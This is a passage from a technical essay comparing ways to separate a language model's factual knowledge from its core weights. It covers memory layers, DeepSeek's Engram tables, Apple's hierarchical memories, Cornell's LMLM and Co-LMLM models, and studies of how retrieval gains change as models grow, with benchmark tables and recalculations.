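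The comparison isn't controlled, since the three models come from different companies with different training methods. The gap in computation may also be much smaller than the gap in size. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion for each token, not many more than the 27 billion that a dense model like Qwen's uses. Perhaps skill depends mainly on the number of parameters used per token, and factual recall on the total number. In that case, the worry that memorised facts crowd out thinking would apply mostly to small dense models. Whether the added facts are worth the memory they occupy would still depend on the task. AA-Omniscience was only one of ten tests in the version of the index that Artificial Analysis used in early September.

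## The case for dividing knowledge between core weights and memory

Some researchers would split a model's knowledge by how often the model needs it. Common phrases, capital cities and everyday facts would stay in core weights that run on every token. The founding year of an obscure museum would go into a memory that the model consults only when it is relevant to the text. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple (2025) observe that some of the parameters in a small Qwen model store Albert Einstein's birthday, and that a phone running the model has to keep those parameters loaded even though a personal assistant rarely needs them. Goedecke made the same complaint about the kings of England. But Pouransari and colleagues would still train the birthday into parameters, and fetch those parameters when a question is about Einstein.

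### Learned memory and external stores

"Memory" here can mean either an external store or a learned memory. An external store holds a fact, such as that Anthony Burgess wrote the novel *The Pianoplayers*, as a sentence or a database entry, which people can read, correct or delete, and which the model can cite. A learned memory holds the same fact as numbers that training has adjusted, usually spread over several rows of a large table that ships with the model. People can't read the fact from these numbers, and there is no entry to correct if it is wrong.

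Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, contrasting "parametric" memories, which are part of the network, with the editable databases of REALM and RETRO.

A learned memory therefore counts as parametric knowledge, wherever the computer stores it. "Offloading" a table from the graphics processor to the computer's ordinary memory moves weights from one chip to another, but the facts stay in the weights.

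### Memory layers

Each layer of a transformer has an attention step, which passes information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, took Llama-style models and replaced three of the feed-forward networks with lookups in one shared table. Each lookup has four steps:

1. The layer takes a query vector q from the token it is processing.
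2. It compares q with a long list of learned keys K and selects the best matches, I.
3. It turns the match scores into proportions that add up to one: s = softmax(K_I · q).
4. It mixes the learned values attached to those keys in the same proportions: y = s · V_I.

Each token uses only a few entries, so a bigger table adds almost no arithmetic. But finding the best keys among millions can take a lot of computation. Berges and colleagues at Meta use a method from *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019), which builds each key from two halves. Two lists of 1,024 half-keys make about a million full keys, and the layer searches only the two short lists.

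They added memories of different sizes to a model with 1.3 billion parameters. With the largest one, it came close to Llama 2 7B on quiz questions, although Meta had trained Llama 2 7B with ten times as much computation:

| Model | Total parameters | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B without memory | 1.3 billion | 7.8 | 32.6 | 13.9 |
| 1.3B with largest memory | 139 billion | 20.8 | 62.1 | 20.5 |
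| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 25.1 | 64.0 | 25.0 |

The memory closed 94 percent of the difference on TriviaQA but only 59 percent on HotpotQA, where a question usually requires the model to combine two facts. This is roughly what one would expect if the memory added facts but little ability to connect them. Natural Questions fits this explanation less well, because it also tests recall and the memory closed only 75 percent of the difference there. The model needed about twenty times as many parameters as Llama 2 7B to get this close, so the memory reduced computation but used a great deal of storage.

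Berges and colleagues also compared memory layers with mixture-of-experts models of about the same total size. At 1.3 billion core parameters, the memory model scored 42.9 on TriviaQA and the mixture-of-experts model 31.5. But the plain model scored 32.6, so the mixture-of-experts model may have been a poor one. With an 8-billion-parameter core, memory raised the score on the MMLU exam from 59.7 to 63.0, but one of the two coding scores fell by 2 points. Replacing more than about three feed-forward networks with memory layers made the models worse, which suggests that a table can't do everything a feed-forward network does.

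### Engram

Cheng and colleagues, from Peking University and the Chinese company DeepSeek, address a different inefficiency, which is that a network needs several layers to work out what a fixed phrase means. In an example they reproduce from earlier research, a network reads "Diana, Princess of Wales", and its internal state at the word "Wales" first represents a country, then a royal title, and only at the sixth layer Diana herself. A table could supply the phrase's meaning almost immediately and leave the remaining layers free for harder work.

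Their table is called Engram. It works like this:

1. The model merges tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters, which shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23 percent.
2. At each position in the text, it takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens. Such short sequences are called n-grams.
3. A hash function, which is a fixed piece of arithmetic, converts each sequence into a row number. There are far too many possible sequences for each to have its own row, so some have to share. Engram uses eight hash functions for each length, each with its own table, because two phrases that share a row in one table will probably have different rows in the others.
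4. The model joins the 16 rows it has found into one vector, and computes a key k and a value v from it.
5. It compares the key with its current internal state h to get a gate, a number between 0 and 1:

α = σ(norm(h) · norm(k) / √d)

6. It multiplies the value by the gate, smooths the result slightly and adds it to its internal state.

Here norm rescales a vector, d is the number of entries in the vector, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The gate matters because the row for a phrase is the same in every text. If the row doesn't fit the context, or belongs to another phrase that shares it, the gate can shrink towards zero.

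The row numbers depend only on the text, so the computer can start fetching rows before the layer needs them. With a memory layer, the computer has to wait until the model has computed the query. When Cheng and colleagues put a table of 100 billion parameters in ordinary computer memory and attached it to a model with 8 billion parameters, the model generated text only 2.8 percent more slowly.

### How much of the budget should go to memory

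Cheng and colleagues asked how a mixture-of-experts model should divide its idle parameters (the total minus those used for each token) between experts and the memory table. At two scales, 5.7 and 9.9 billion parameters, they moved idle parameters from experts to the table while holding the total and the number used per token constant. Prediction error followed a U-shaped curve and was lowest with 20 to 25 percent of the idle parameters in the table. At the larger scale, the error fell slightly, from 1.7248 with no table to 1.7109. A model with 60 percent of its idle parameters in the table did about as well as one with none. Beyond that, losing experts raised the error more than the table reduced it.

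They then trained larger models on 262 billion tokens each. Every model in this table uses 3.8 billion parameters per token, and the first two have the same total size, 26.7 billion:

| Test | No memory | 5.7B memory | 18.5B memory, 39.5B total |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (quiz facts) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA (many obscure facts) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| MMLU (exams) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
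| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 70.1 | 73.8 | 76.4 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

The biggest gains at equal size are in reasoning, even though the memory is designed to store knowledge. PopQA scores barely changed until the total number of parameters grew, which fits Li's finding that recall depends mostly on total parameters. If experts and table rows store facts about equally well, swapping one for the other won't add many facts, but it may reduce the processing the network has to do. As evidence of this, Cheng and colleagues found that the representations at layer 5 of the model with memory most resembled those at about layer 12 of the model without it.

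The saving also seems to help the model use its context. On a test that hides several items in a long text and asks for all of them, the Engram model scored 97.0 and the ordinary model 84.2, even when both had the same prediction error before long-text training.

Cheng and colleagues then switched off the table in a trained model. The model kept only 29 percent of its TriviaQA score, but between 81 and 93 percent of its scores on reading comprehension, where the passage supplies the facts. This is some of the most direct evidence that facts and text processing can occupy different parts of one network. The result is weaker evidence about reasoning. Cheng and colleagues concentrated on these two kinds of test because a model trained with a table behaves erratically on mixed tasks once the table is off.

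### Apple's hierarchical memories

Pouransari and colleagues fetch memory by topic rather than by phrase. They sort 3.2 billion web documents by content into 16 groups, split each group into 16 smaller ones, and repeat the split until there are four levels, with 65,536 groups at the lowest. Each group can have its own block of parameters, and the blocks form a memory bank.

When a question arrives, a small separate model converts it into a vector and finds the closest of the 16 top groups, then the closest group within that one, and so on. The system fetches the blocks along this path and attaches them to the feed-forward networks of a small "anchor" model, which always runs. Training uses the same lookup, so a document about chemistry updates the anchor model and the blocks on its path, but not the blocks about football. Pouransari and colleagues argue that this protects rare facts, which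 unrelated text would otherwise gradually overwrite.

Their smallest anchor has 160 million parameters and fetches 18 million more from a bank of 4.6 billion. They compared it with ordinary models on two groups of tests, in percent:

| Model | Common knowledge | Specific knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 160M, no memory | 45.9 | 34.1 |
| 160M plus 18M fetched | 48.7 | 40.3 |
| 410M, no memory | 52.3 | 40.9 |
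| 410M, no memory, trained twice as long | 53.2 | 41.1 |

The last row is the fairest comparison, because the model with memory also trained twice as long as the first model. On specific knowledge, the small model nearly matched one with more than twice as many active parameters. It stayed well behind on common knowledge, as expected if the anchor stores common knowledge. The labels are rough, though, because the specific-knowledge group includes HellaSwag and PIQA, which mostly test common sense.

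When Pouransari and colleagues replaced the right memory block with a general-purpose one of the same size, the score on specific knowledge dropped from 40.3 to 35.7. Memory helped most with rare facts. A model with 1.4 billion parameters gave the correct atomic number for 17 percent of the elements mentioned least in its training text, and for 83 percent once it had a memory.

Pouransari and colleagues also tested retrieval from an external store. On specific knowledge, a 410-million-parameter model scored 38.5 on its own, 41.6 with passages from Wikipedia, 44.5 with learned memory and 45.7 with both. Learned memory helped more than retrieval, but adding retrieval still improved the score. The retriever was basic, though, and the models had not been trained to follow instructions, so a better search system might well reverse the order. The researchers regard the two methods as complementary.

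It is also easier to remove knowledge from this design than from Engram. Blocking the most relevant sixteenth of the bank cut one model's accuracy on atomic numbers from 70 to 20 percent, which is why Pouransari and colleagues suggest the design for private data. However, removing a block removes a whole topic, so this method can't delete just one wrong date.

### Engram in the models of 2026

DeepSeek adopted Engram within the year. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), its report on a model released in September, describes a network with 552 billion backbone parameters and another 196 billion in Engram tables. The model uses 16 billion parameters for each token it generates. The tables make up about 27 percent of the parameters not used for a given token, close to the best share Cheng and colleagues found in models a hundredth of the size.

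According to DeepSeek, the V4.1-Flash base model has world knowledge comparable to the older V4 Pro's, with a third of the parameters. That count seems to exclude the Engram tables, which bring the model to a little under half of V4 Pro's size. DeepSeek also changed the attention mechanism and improved the training data, so the comparison can't isolate what Engram contributed. The model still trails much larger ones on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge. Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), in *DeepSeek V4.1重回国产一哥*, likewise reported that V4.1-Flash beat V4 Pro except in amount of knowledge.

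Outside researchers have since tested what the tables hold. In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) set every entry in the V4.1-Flash tables to zero, and the model's PopQA score fell from about 52 to 16. Its answers were still well formed, but the facts were wrong. In the question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?", the gate was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". When they compressed the tables to about one bit per number, the model lost 6.2 points on the least popular quarter of subjects and 1.5 on the most popular quarter. With the compressed tables, it named Ellen Gilchrist as the author of *The Pianoplayers* instead of Burgess.

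The model seems to have learned the division that this position recommends, since rare names rely on the memory far more than common words do. But a model that loses facts when its memory table is removed might have stored them elsewhere if it had never had the table. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, the model without memory scored almost the same on PopQA as the model of equal size with it.

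Alibaba has built similar tables. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes n-gram tables with the same kind of gate and gives the same practical reasons for using them, namely that they add almost no computation per token and can be stored in ordinary memory. TecnoAndroid's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* points out that Google's small Gemma models use a related technique.

The best design for the memory is still an open question. Cheng and colleagues found that error fell steadily as they added rows to a table. *Tensorizing Engram* (2026) found only modest gains from adding more hash functions, but better results from a table in which related phrases share components. *NGM* (2026) proposes building a memory from the token vectors a model already has, which needs no extra training.

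### What learned memory means for the other two positions

These results support the case for larger stores of knowledge fairly well. All of these systems store facts in trained parameters, and adding memory parameters usually increased the model's knowledge. But the results weaken the claim that all this knowledge has to be used in the computation for every token.

Learned memory also keeps some of the advantage that knowledge in the weights has over search. In the earlier example, a model planning breakfasts for a man on simvastatin would find the drug's interaction with grapefruit only if it searched for it. Engram looks up every short sequence in the text, so the drug's name retrieves its rows without a search, though those rows might contain nothing useful about grapefruit. Apple's method is less reliable here because it chooses blocks based on the question as a whole. A request for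 breakfast ideas could easily fetch the blocks about recipes and leave the ones about medicines on the disk.

The experiments support one premise of Karpathy's cognitive core. Memory took over much of the factual recall, reading comprehension mostly survived without the memory, and moving some of the lookup work out of the main network improved reasoning. But the experiments don't support the premise about stale facts, because the table keeps a former prime minister's name until someone retrains it. The core of V4.1-Flash is also hundreds of times larger than the billion parameters Karpathy had in mind.

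These experiments also cannot measure the offloading gap, because all the models learned their facts in training. Measuring it requires a model whose developers kept the facts out of every parameter, including those in the memory.

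## What happens when models are trained not to memorise facts

Researchers at Cornell University have trained small models that look facts up instead of memorising them. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues introduced the first version, LMLM, in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025). The published version (2026) changed "Large" in the title to "Limited", which better describes the aim of limiting what the weights hold. Feldman, Zhao and colleagues then gave the model a different way to search in *CO-LMLM* (2026). Both groups compared their models with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same text, so their experiments come much closer to measuring the offloading gap than the work on learned memory does.

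### Leaving facts out of the loss

An ordinary model that reads "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769" during training has to predict the date. If it gives the right token a low probability, it receives a large penalty, called the loss, which pushes the weights towards memorising the date. Zhao and colleagues put a lookup into the sentence before the model sees it:

Napoleon was born on [Napoleon, birth date → August 15, 1769] August 15, 1769.

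The model learns to write the part before the arrow, which is a database query. The part after the arrow is the database's reply, and it doesn't count towards the loss:

L = −Σ mₜ · log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

xₜ is the token at position t. The factor mₜ is 0 for tokens in the reply and for the marker that closes the lookup, and 1 for all other tokens.

The date after the brackets still counts, but by then the model can copy it. Suppose a model without the lookup gives the date's first token a probability of 0.001. The penalty is 6.9. With the reply in front of it, the model might give the same token a probability of 0.95, which makes the penalty 0.05 and leaves the weights almost unchanged. (The two probabilities are invented.)

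Marking the facts by hand would be far too slow, so Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o annotate 1,000 documents, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate its annotations, and ran that model over about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. This gave them a database of 54.6 million facts. To check that the method prevents memorisation, they trained models on biographies of invented authors and tracked the loss on the facts in the database's replies. The loss on these facts fell quickly in ordinary training but stayed high when they excluded the replies from the training loss.

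The largest LMLM has 382 million parameters. On FactScore, which splits a generated biography into separate claims and checks each one, it scored 31.9, compared with 14.0 for the ordinary model and 34.0 for Meta's Llama 2 7B. With the database switched off, its score fell to 12.8.

### Searching with the model's internal state

LMLM can store only facts that fit the pattern of a subject, a relation and a value. It also has to put its query into words, and a query with unusual wording can miss the right entry. Co-LMLM has neither restriction. A fact can be any short piece of text, and the model searches with its hidden state, the list of numbers it has computed from the text so far and would normally use to predict the next token. It works like this:

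1. The model writes until it produces a special marker, which means that a fact should come next.
2. The system takes the hidden state at the marker as the query.
3. It finds the stored entry whose vector is closest to the query and inserts that entry's text. If no entry is similar enough, the model carries on without one.
4. The model reads the inserted text and continues writing.

When Feldman and colleagues asked who wrote *Smoke*, for example, the model immediately produced the marker, received "Lisa Unger" and used the name in its answer.

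The next-token loss excludes the inserted facts, as in LMLM, but includes the opening marker so that the model learns when to produce one. A second loss, called a contrastive loss, trains the search. Each marked fact comes with a question that it answers, such as "When was Napoleon born?", which Co-LMLM also turns into a vector. The contrastive loss is low when the vector at a marker is close to the vector of its own question and far from those of the other questions in the same training batch. It also trains the reverse match, from each question to its marker. Two documents that give Napoleon's birth date in different words should therefore end up with similar vectors at the marker, since both have to match similar questions. The total loss is the next-token loss plus 0.25 times the contrastive loss.

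After training, Feldman and colleagues run the model over the text once more and save the hidden state at every marker, together with the fact that follows it. They got about 240 million entries from Wikipedia.

The hidden state seems to be a much better query than a written question. Co-LMLM scored 36.9 on TriviaQA, compared with 15.4 for a variant that learned from the same annotated text but wrote out its questions. Part of the difference may come from the separate network that encoded the written questions. But a person can read a written question, and the model can send it to any search engine. Co-LMLM's vectors work only with an index that the same model built, and Feldman and colleagues leave open how to keep the index usable after further training changes the model.

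A check of 790 of their annotations, done mostly by Claude Opus 5, found 76 percent correct in every respect. The annotators missed only 19 of 723 facts, but the model can still memorise those because they stay in the ordinary training text.

### Scores with and without the store

Feldman and colleagues trained models with 135 million and 360 million parameters on Wikipedia, and another pair with 360 million parameters on 90 billion tokens of educational web pages. They used the same settings for both models in each pair. The training compute is only roughly equal, because Co-LMLM also processes the questions and annotating the text takes extra computation.

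| Model | TriviaQA | SimpleQA Verified | PopQA (rare subjects) | FactScore | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 135M | 6.4 | 0.1 | 15.2 | 10.4 | 38.2 |
| Co-LMLM, 135M | 28.4 | 18.2 | 47.3 | 35.0 | 40.5 |
| The same without its store | 4.7 | 1.0 | 15.4 | 18.0 | 21.7 |
| Ordinary, 360M | 7.5 | 0.3 | 16.2 | 10.0 | 46.3 |
| Co-LMLM, 360M | 31.4 | 21.2 | 46.5 | 34.2 | 47.4 |
| The same without its store | 6.0 | 0.7 | 13.5 | 18.7 | 27.4 |
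| Ordinary, 360M, web text | 18.6 | 1.3 | 18.9 | 11.9 | 50.5 |
| Co-LMLM, 360M, web text | 36.9 | 21.7 | 50.6 | 33.3 | 54.5 |
| The same without its store | 9.2 | 0.5 | 17.3 | 16.2 | 33.3 |

With its store, Co-LMLM beats the ordinary model by a wide margin on every test except T-REx, which asks the model to finish a factual statement. Its lead on T-REx is only 1 to 4 points. Co-LMLM also beats the older LMLM, which Feldman and colleagues retrained with better annotations, on almost every test. At 360 million parameters, the older LMLM scored 15.6 on TriviaQA and 5.6 on SimpleQA Verified.

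The scores without a store are weak evidence of missing knowledge for the models trained on Wikipedia. The 360-million-parameter model scored 6.0 on TriviaQA without its store, but the ordinary model scored only 7.5, so there was little quiz knowledge to leave out. The models trained on web text are more informative, because the ordinary model scored 18.6 and Co-LMLM without its store scored 9.2, about half as much.

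Some knowledge clearly remains in the weights, since the web-trained Co-LMLM still completed a third of the T-REx statements without its store. It may have guessed some of them from the rest of the sentence, as one can often guess a nationality from a name. The FactScore column is harder to explain, because Co-LMLM without its store did better than the ordinary model at every size. FactScore measures the share of claims that are correct, so a model that makes vaguer claims could score higher without knowing more.

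### Language understanding

Leaving out the facts did little harm to language understanding. Feldman and colleagues averaged five multiple-choice tests, mostly of common sense, on which random guessing would score 30.7:

| Model size and training text | Ordinary | Co-LMLM |
|---|---|---|
| 135M, Wikipedia | 38.4 | 38.5 |
| 360M, Wikipedia | 41.8 | 40.6 |
| 360M, web text | 55.0 | 55.1 |

Not having to store facts made no visible difference to Co-LMLM's results on tests where lookup is little help. If memorised facts crowd out other abilities, as Karpathy suspects, a model that no longer has to store them should get better at something else. The 360-million-parameter Co-LMLM did predict text better than the ordinary model, with a perplexity of 10.5 compared with 14.0 on articles from Simple English Wikipedia, but it could look up the facts in those articles as it read.

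This is only mild evidence against Karpathy. The models trained on Wikipedia scored about ten points above guessing, so these tests could easily miss a small improvement. The two models trained on web text scored well above guessing and still tied.

### Why lookups fail

Feldman and colleagues examined 100 PopQA questions, of which Co-LMLM got 45 wrong. In 32 of those, it searched at the right moment but retrieved the wrong fact. In 12, it never searched for the answer. In the remaining case, it retrieved the right fact but failed to use it. These small models were therefore good at copying a retrieved answer but less good at finding one.

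Some of the wrong results came from ambiguous questions. At least five books are called *Rage*, and the model answered Bob Woodward when the answer key listed Jonathan Kellerman. Others were plain mistakes. A search for the director of a film called *The Photo* returned a cinematographer and then details of a photography magazine.

The model can also fail to search for the fact it needs. When Feldman and colleagues asked who wrote the screenplay for *Mary's Ankle*, it started to describe the film and looked up the year, genre and director, but never the screenwriter. Forcing a lookup at the end of the question produced the right name.

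They then forced a lookup on every question, leaving the model to write its own query. The biggest gain was on T-REx with the 135-million-parameter model, where the score rose 9.3 points, from 40.5 to 49.8. The poor T-REx results in the first table are therefore partly due to the model often failing to search. On the full set of 1,399 PopQA questions, forcing a lookup corrected 101 answers but made 63 wrong that had been right.

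### The comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.5

Feldman and colleagues report that their best 360-million-parameter Co-LMLM model scored 21.7 on SimpleQA Verified, about the same as GPT-4o mini and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5. They took the larger models' scores from a public leaderboard. Co-LMLM could consult 240 million facts, while Claude had to answer without looking anything up. Haas and colleagues note that models with tools get nearly everything right on this test, so Claude would almost certainly score far higher than 21.7 with a search engine. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may also have lost points by declining to answer, as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 often did when Epoch AI ran the test.

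For a fairer comparison, Feldman and colleagues gave both Co-LMLM and the ordinary model a simple form of retrieval, which finds four passages from Wikipedia by matching words and puts them in front of the question. These are the results for the web-trained models with 360 million parameters:

| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA Verified | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, closed-book | 18.6 | 18.9 | 1.3 | 50.5 |
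| Ordinary with passages | 42.5 | 33.9 | 15.3 | 86.4 |
| Co-LMLM with its store | 36.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 | 54.5 |
| Co-LMLM with its store, lookup forced | 43.3 | 53.3 | 27.6 | 59.3 |
| Co-LMLM with its store and passages | 48.8 | 51.8 | 27.8 | 86.5 |

When given passages, the ordinary model overtakes Co-LMLM on TriviaQA and T-REx. Since it gets passages for every question, the best comparison is probably Co-LMLM with a forced lookup. The two are about equal on TriviaQA, while Co-LMLM leads by 19 points on PopQA and 12 on SimpleQA Verified, and trails by 27 on T-REx. We may learn little about either design from the T-REx result, because T-REx statements come from Wikipedia and a search can return the exact sentence the model has to complete.

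The offloaded model did better on questions about rare facts in this experiment, so the offloading gap there is negative. Much of that lead could come from the search method. Co-LMLM uses a search learned during training, while the ordinary model got a basic word search and had no training in using the passages. When both models have passages, Co-LMLM also has its own store as an extra source. The most useful missing result is the score of an ordinary model given Co-LMLM's store and search method.

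Training on more text still helps with common knowledge. The 1.7-billion-parameter model in SmolLM2, a family of small open models, was trained on 11 trillion tokens. It scored 45.1 on TriviaQA without lookup, while the best Co-LMLM scored 36.9 with its store. On PopQA, Co-LMLM did better, scoring 50.6 to SmolLM2's 24.0. The 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 was trained on about 44 times as much text as the ordinary model in the table. With the same four passages, it scored 52.2 on TriviaQA, almost 10 points more than the ordinary model and 3 more than Co-LMLM with both sources. The extra training may have given it more knowledge or only made it better at reading, but either way the training still helped when the model had retrieved passages.

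### Deleting facts from the store

If the facts are in a store, deleting them should make the model forget. Both groups tested this with TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The tester trains the model on the whole set, then tries to make it forget 5 percent. Ideally, the model should then behave like one that never learned that 5 percent, and should answer everything else as well as before. A statistical test compares the two models, and a p-value above 0.05 means they do not differ significantly.

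Feldman and colleagues added the authors' biographies to Co-LMLM's store, trained the model on the questions, and then deleted the entries for the authors it was supposed to forget. The model passed the test without further training or any loss of general performance. Negative Preference Optimization, which trains a model away from the unwanted answers, damaged knowledge of the other authors as well. Zhao and colleagues had found similar results with LMLM.

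The test suits these models unusually well. The authors are fictional, so the models couldn't have learned about them anywhere else, and Zhao and colleagues assumed that the database covered them completely. A real fact, by contrast, could appear in a sentence that the annotators missed, or follow from other facts that remain in the store. Co-LMLM also saves an entry for every marked span, so a well-known fact may have many entries, and someone would have to find them all to delete it. When a search finds nothing similar enough, Co-LMLM predicts from its weights instead, which still hold some facts. Deleting an entry makes forgetting much easier, but it doesn't guarantee that a real fact is gone.

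### Larger models and harder questions

All the models in these experiments are tiny by current standards, and most of the tests cover the kind of fact found in an encyclopedia. Feldman and colleagues leave larger training runs and practical tasks for later work.

Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026), in *Search From the Start*, also insert searches into the training text and leave the results out of the loss, but their models write ordinary search queries and read passages from the web. They trained models with up to 3.3 billion parameters and compared each with an ordinary model trained with about the same amount of compute. They gave the ordinary models the same queries and search results at test time. At every size, the models that had learned to search during training scored higher on average across eight sets of questions, half of which require combining two or more facts.

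The advantage shrank but didn't disappear when Ponkshe and colleagues gave both kinds of model many examples of search after the main training, and the ordinary models lagged most at small sizes. This is better evidence than the comparison with Claude because compute and search results are matched. But they aimed to teach search early rather than to keep facts out of the weights, so we can't infer from the result how much those facts would have helped.

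Ponkshe and colleagues also tested the Cornell models. When the models had similar sources to search, one of the team's own matched Co-LMLM, and another beat LMLM on six of the eight test sets but scored slightly lower on average. LMLM did especially well on PopQA. Ponkshe and colleagues point out that PopQA's questions come from a database of subjects, relations and values, much like the one LMLM consults, so its score there may overstate its ability.

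None of this work tests an agent that has to plan a long task. Cornell's Co-LMLM may not transfer easily to one, because it searches when it is about to state a fact. A model planning breakfast for a man who takes simvastatin might put "half a grapefruit" on the menu. Grapefruit interacts with simvastatin, but the model isn't stating a fact about the drug, so it would probably not produce the marker that triggers a search.

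## Whether retrieval is worth less as models grow

The Cornell models and those of Ponkshe and colleagues are hundreds of times smaller than the leading models. If retrieval helps less as models grow, results from small models will exaggerate how much a store helps a large one. Several groups have measured this trend, all with ordinary models that learned facts in training and were then given a store.

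### A store of 1.4 trillion tokens

In *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, Shao, He and colleagues (2024) built a datastore of 1.4 trillion tokens from web pages, books, papers and code, and gave models the three most relevant passages for each question. Llama 2 7B improved from 64.1 to 77.0 on TriviaQA and from 26.6 to 34.6 on Natural Questions, but only from 45.8 to 49.3 on the MMLU exam. Quiz scores kept rising as the datastore grew, with no obvious limit. With the datastore, the 7-billion-parameter model beat the 13-billion-parameter model without it on quiz questions, but never matched it on MMLU.

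This evidence gives some reason to think better models might gain more from retrieval, though none of it measures the offloading gap. Pythia, an older family of models, did no better than guessing on MMLU, even with the store and 12 billion parameters. OLMo models, which were trained on more and better text, did gain from the store on MMLU. The two families benefited about equally on quiz questions. Copying an answer from a passage seems to be an easy skill that models learn early, while reasoning from a passage takes a more capable model.

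### Retrieving from the training data

In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time Is a Compute Multiplier* (2025), Fang, Voice and colleagues trained five models with 6.4 to 77.8 billion parameters on web pages, scientific papers, Wikipedia and mathematics, then used the same text as the retrieval store. For each question, one small network found the 100 closest passages and another, the reranker, put the most useful ones first.

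They expressed the benefit as a compute multiplier, in three steps:

1. They took the five models' MMLU scores without retrieval and fitted an S-shaped curve to them:

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.6907 / (1 + e^(−0.7968 · (log₁₀ C − 22.39)))

C is the training compute in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations). Guessing scores 0.25, and the curve levels off at 0.94, which they took as the highest achievable score.

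2. They took a model's score with retrieval and used the curve to find how much compute an unaided model would need to match it.

3. They divided that figure by the compute they had actually used to train the model.

The largest model, for example, took 7.34 × 10²³ FLOP to train and scored 81.9 percent with retrieval. The curve reaches 81.9 percent at 2.11 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 2.88 times as much. The last column of this table is a recalculation explained below:

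| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU alone | MMLU with retrieval | Multiplier | Multiplier, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4B | 5.64 × 10²¹ | 48.7 | 60.6 | 5.28 | 7.8 |
| 12.6B | 1.90 × 10²² | 60.2 | 69.4 | 7.17 | 4.9 |
| 23.3B | 7.04 × 10²² | 66.2 | 74.1 | 4.74 | 4.3 |
| 36.8B | 1.74 × 10²³ | 71.1 | 77.8 | 4.23 | 4.0 |
| 77.8B | 7.34 × 10²³ | 76.3 | 81.9 | 2.88 | 4.0 |

The published multiplier rises and then falls. Fang and colleagues take the rise as a sign that retrieval works better with a better model, and the fall as diminishing returns.

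Both may be partly due to step 3, which divides a compute figure read from the curve by the model's actual compute. The 12.6-billion-parameter model scored 60.2 percent without retrieval, above the 57.9 percent the curve predicts, so its multiplier includes a lead that did not come from retrieval. The largest model scored about 1.4 points below the curve, so its multiplier is too low. The recalculation takes both compute figures from the curve, one for the score without retrieval and one for the score with it. Calculated this way, the multiplier falls from the start but levels off at about 4.

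The gain in percentage points also shrank, from 11.9 for the smallest model to 5.5 for the largest. But the largest model had fewer mistakes left to correct. Retrieval closed 26 percent of the gap between the smallest model's score without retrieval and the 94 percent ceiling, and 31 percent of the same gap for the largest model. So large models seem to use retrieved text at least as well as small ones, and they gain fewer points mainly because they already know more of the answers.

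Most of the gain evidently came from useful information in the training text that the models could have learned but hadn't, rather than from new information. When Fang and colleagues cut the store down to roughly the amount of text each model had trained on, the MMLU scores were about the same. About 14 percent of MMLU questions appear in the training data, but removing every document that overlapped with a question made little difference, so retrieving the test questions doesn't explain most of the gain.

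Retrieval helped more in science and mathematics (an average multiplier of 6.16) than in the humanities (2.52). This is surprising if retrieval mainly supplies facts. Fang and colleagues suggest that technical knowledge may be harder to learn in training, and that reading extra text may also let a model do more processing on the question.

### Adding the store to Llama 3.1 8B

They also attached the store to a finished model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. In some tests the model answered each question several times and they kept the most common answer, a method called self-consistency:

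| Method | MMLU | SimpleQA | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 71.6 | 1.5 | 48.7 | 30.6 |
| Self-consistency | 75.3 | – | 55.9 | 31.4 |
| Retrieval with reranker | 77.7 | 74.0 | 56.8 | 34.8 |
| Retrieval, reranker and self-consistency | 81.0 | – | 64.3 | 36.1 |
| The same with more varied passages | 82.1 | – | 64.4 | 36.8 |

The study's most dramatic result was on SimpleQA, where a model that knew almost none of the answers got about three quarters of them right once it could look them up. SimpleQA suits this method because over 70 percent of its answers are on Wikipedia. The model scored 55.4 with a widely used 2023 copy of Wikipedia and 69.0 with a newer copy that kept the tables and information boxes. Adding the other web pages that SimpleQA's writers had cited raised the score to 85.2.

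Fang and colleagues estimate that all their methods together improve MMLU scores as much as 11 times the training compute would. That estimate compares a score of 82.1 with the methods to 71.6 without them, but a model without a store can also answer several times, which raises its score to 75.3. Retrieval with the reranker alone was worth 3.56 times the compute. Both estimates are rough because they use the curve from the team's own five models, and Meta trained Llama on far more text per parameter.

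### Extending the trend to larger models

It is tempting to ask when the multiplier would reach 1, the point at which retrieval no longer helps. Suppose we draw a straight line from the highest published value, 7.17, to the last one, 2.88, with both the multiplier m and the compute C on logarithmic scales:

log₁₀ m = 0.459 − 0.25 · (log₁₀ C − 23.87)

The multiplier m is 1 when log₁₀ m is 0, so log₁₀ C must be 23.87 + 0.459 / 0.25, or about 25.7. That is roughly 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 70 times the compute of the largest model in the study.

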